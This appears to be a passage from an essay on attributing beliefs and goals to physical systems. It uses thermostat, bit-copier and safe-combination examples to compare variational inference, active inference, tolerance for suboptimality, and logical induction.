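The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the exact posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ is the posterior. The last term does not depend on $q$. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains all distributions, the belief with the lowest free energy is therefore the posterior, and the method reduces to Bayes' theorem. If $\mathcal{B}$ is smaller, the method gives the member of $\mathcal{B}$ with the lowest divergence. The first formula also avoids the sum over all hidden states that gives $p(s)$, which is part of why exact updating takes so much computation.

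This rule can provide an interpretation of the household thermostat with the 90% sensor, which previously had no consistent interpretation for its room. Suppose the only allowed beliefs are a 0.7 probability that the room is cold, attached to the calling state, and a 0.05 probability that it is cold, attached to the idle state. The exact posteriors below start from the attached belief and account for what the heater does.

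| Thermostat before | Reading | Exact posterior for cold | Allowed belief with lowest free energy | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calling (0.7) | low | 0.59 | 0.7 | calling |
| calling (0.7) | high | 0.02 | 0.05 | idle |
| idle (0.05) | low | 0.74 | 0.7 | calling |
| idle (0.05) | high | 0.03 | 0.05 | idle |

In every row, the thermostat moves to the state with the best allowed belief, so an observer can say that it tracks the room as well as these two beliefs permit. This doesn't establish whether its heating choices are also optimal.

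Variational inference allows for coarse memory but not for random faults. The noisy copier still fails, because either of its states can follow either input, so both would have to represent the same belief.

The observer must also justify the family. If it has only one member, every machine counts as updating perfectly, because it has no alternative to believe. The values 0.7 and 0.05 were chosen to fit the thermostat, and nearby values would have worked too.

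### Goals as distributions over observations

Active inference extends the method from belief to action, with a goal distribution $g$ over observations in place of a reward. Levine writes the score of a policy, called its expected free energy, as

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(s_t)\right] - \sum_t I(h_t; s_t).$$

The quantity $-\log g(s_t)$ is the surprise of an observation under the goal. If an animal's goal is a body temperature of 37 degrees, feeling cold is surprising, and the animal can reduce the surprise by finding shelter. The term $I(h_t; s_t)$ is the mutual information between the hidden state and the observation, which measures how much the system expects to learn about the hidden state from the observation. A system should choose the policy with the lowest score.

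Without the information term, this would rank policies in the same way as maximising a reward of $\log g(s_t)$ at each step. Any bounded reward that depends only on observations can be written this way, up to a constant. The information term changes which action is best. Suppose the room is cold with probability 0.5, heating costs nothing, and the thermostat has a mild preference for high readings, with $g(\text{high}) = 0.55$ and $g(\text{low}) = 0.45$. The figures below are for one step with the 90% sensor, using natural logarithms.

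| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high reading | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Expected surprise under the goal | 0.634 | 0.714 |
| Expected information | 0.146 | 0.355 |
| Expected free energy | 0.488 | 0.359 |

Under the reward $\log g(s_t)$, the thermostat should heat, since heating makes high readings more likely. Under expected free energy, it should leave the heater off, because a heated room is almost certainly warm and the reading would add little information, whereas an unheated room could easily be warm or cold. If the goal distribution gave high readings a probability of 0.9, the thermostat should heat under both rules.

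A reward maximiser has to plan ahead to see that information is useful, and Levine describes the information term as a substitute for that planning that takes less computation. The term also helps answer an old objection that a system that only minimised surprise would stay in a dark, quiet room.

An observer can therefore fit more goals to the same behaviour. A thermostat that leaves the heater off when the room's temperature is uncertain might be saving fuel, or it might be finding out how cold the room is. The goal also concerns the sensor's readings rather than the room, so a sensor stuck on "high" would satisfy it in a freezing house. A POMDP, by contrast, can reward the warmth itself. None of this depends on the free energy principle's claim that every persisting physical system can be described in these terms.

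### Accepting a bounded shortfall

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is for an observer to accept a system as pursuing a goal if its expected reward is within some tolerance $\delta$ of the best possible. Richens and Everitt put this kind of bound on the doctor's regret, though they wanted to recover a causal model, not to decide what counts as an agent.

The bit-copying problem shows the drawback of allowing a tolerance. With the fair coin and the 90% sensor, the best possible reward is 0.9 per step. The 64 deterministic two-state machines earn the following long-run rewards per step.

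| Reward per step | Number of machines | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 52 | 0.40 |
| 0.23 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.80 |

The noisy copier earns 0.74, so the observer needs a tolerance of at least 0.16 to accept it. At that tolerance, the observer must also accept the four machines that earn 0.77, each of which copies the next reading in one of its states and ignores it in the other. At a tolerance of 0.4, the observer has to accept 58 of the 64 machines, including every one whose output never changes, so Dennett's lectern would count as trying to guess the bit.

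A tolerance also allows more interpretations of the same machine. The perfect copier was optimal for matching the hidden bit under any assumed sensor accuracy above one half. If the assumed accuracy $a$ is below one half, copying earns $a$ and doing the opposite earns $1 - a$, so copying falls short by $1 - 2a$. A tolerance of 0.16 therefore allows any accuracy down to 0.42. The observer could then say that the copier wants to match the bit and believes its sensor is usually wrong, but still copies the sensor.

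For beliefs, the form of the tolerance matters as much as its size. Suppose the belief attached to each state must always be within some distance of the exact posterior. Either state of the noisy copier can follow either input, so each state's belief has to be close to both 0.9 and 0.1. The best choice is 0.5, which is always off by 0.4 and carries no information about the bit. This is true even if the copier fails only once in a billion steps. Bounding the average error works better. If the states carry beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, the belief is exactly right on 80% of steps and off by 0.8 on the other 20%, for an average error of 0.16. With one fault in a billion steps, the average error is almost zero. But a machine that always holds a belief of 0.5 has an average error of only 0.4, so a bound looser than that excludes no machine.

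A policy can be close to optimal on average and still fail badly in rare situations. Suppose a policy's probability of success is within $\delta$ of the best, and a history with no success so far occurs with probability $w$. The splicing argument then shows only that the policy's shortfall after that history is at most $\delta / w$. If $\delta$ and $w$ are both 0.01, the bound is 1, so the policy could be as bad as possible from then on. An observer can easily interpret the chess program that blunders in one position out of a million as wanting to win, but its moves in the position where it blunders give no reason for that interpretation on their own.

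Some researchers use a score instead of a cut-off. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measures called agency and intention quotient for probabilistic decision makers, to help assign responsibility when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. An observer can use a score without deciding how much imperfection is too much, but anyone who assigns responsibility still has to decide that.

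### Knowing a fact without its consequences

These remedies allow a system to be forgetful, coarse or error-prone, but none of them describes a system that believes something and has not yet worked out what follows from it. An example is the person who knew that a jar held seven biscuits but had not considered the square of seven.

Suppose a clerk knows that the combination of a safe is the smaller prime factor of 8051. The answer is 83, since 83 × 97 = 8051, and arithmetic is the same in every possible world. Any probability distribution over worlds that fit the clerk's knowledge therefore gives 83 a probability of 1. Given this attributed belief, the clerk should open the safe immediately, but a real clerk first has to spend some time on division.

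An observer could compare the clerk only with other slow calculators, none of whom opens the safe sooner. That would excuse the delay, but the combination would still be 83 in the world the observer attributes to the clerk. Variational inference does not help, because every member of the allowed family is a distribution over worlds, and so gives the same probability to any two statements that are true in the same worlds. A tolerance for error would have to be very large, since before doing the sum the clerk might give 83 no more credence than any other small prime.

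The observer could treat the combination as if it were an ordinary hidden variable, which might be 79, 83 or 89. This fits the clerk's hesitation, but it includes worlds in which arithmetic is different. It also makes thinking look like a fault, because the clerk's belief changes during silent work, when no informative observation arrives and Bayesian filtering would leave the belief about a fixed combination unchanged. An observer could repair this by drawing the system's boundary inside the clerk and treating the results of the divisions as inputs from a calculator, but the beliefs would then belong to only part of the clerk.

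Levine describes logical induction, a theory made for this kind of uncertainty. It assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements, as if each were a share that pays 1 if the statement is true, and revises the prices as a slow process proves more theorems. The prices are acceptable if no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them. A reasoner can then have a definite degree of confidence that 83 divides 8051 before anyone has done the division. To apply this to a machine, an observer would need a rule that translates its internal states into prices, as an interpretation map translates them into probabilities. McGregor and colleagues expect that adding the form of a belief to their framework would take a good deal of new mathematics.
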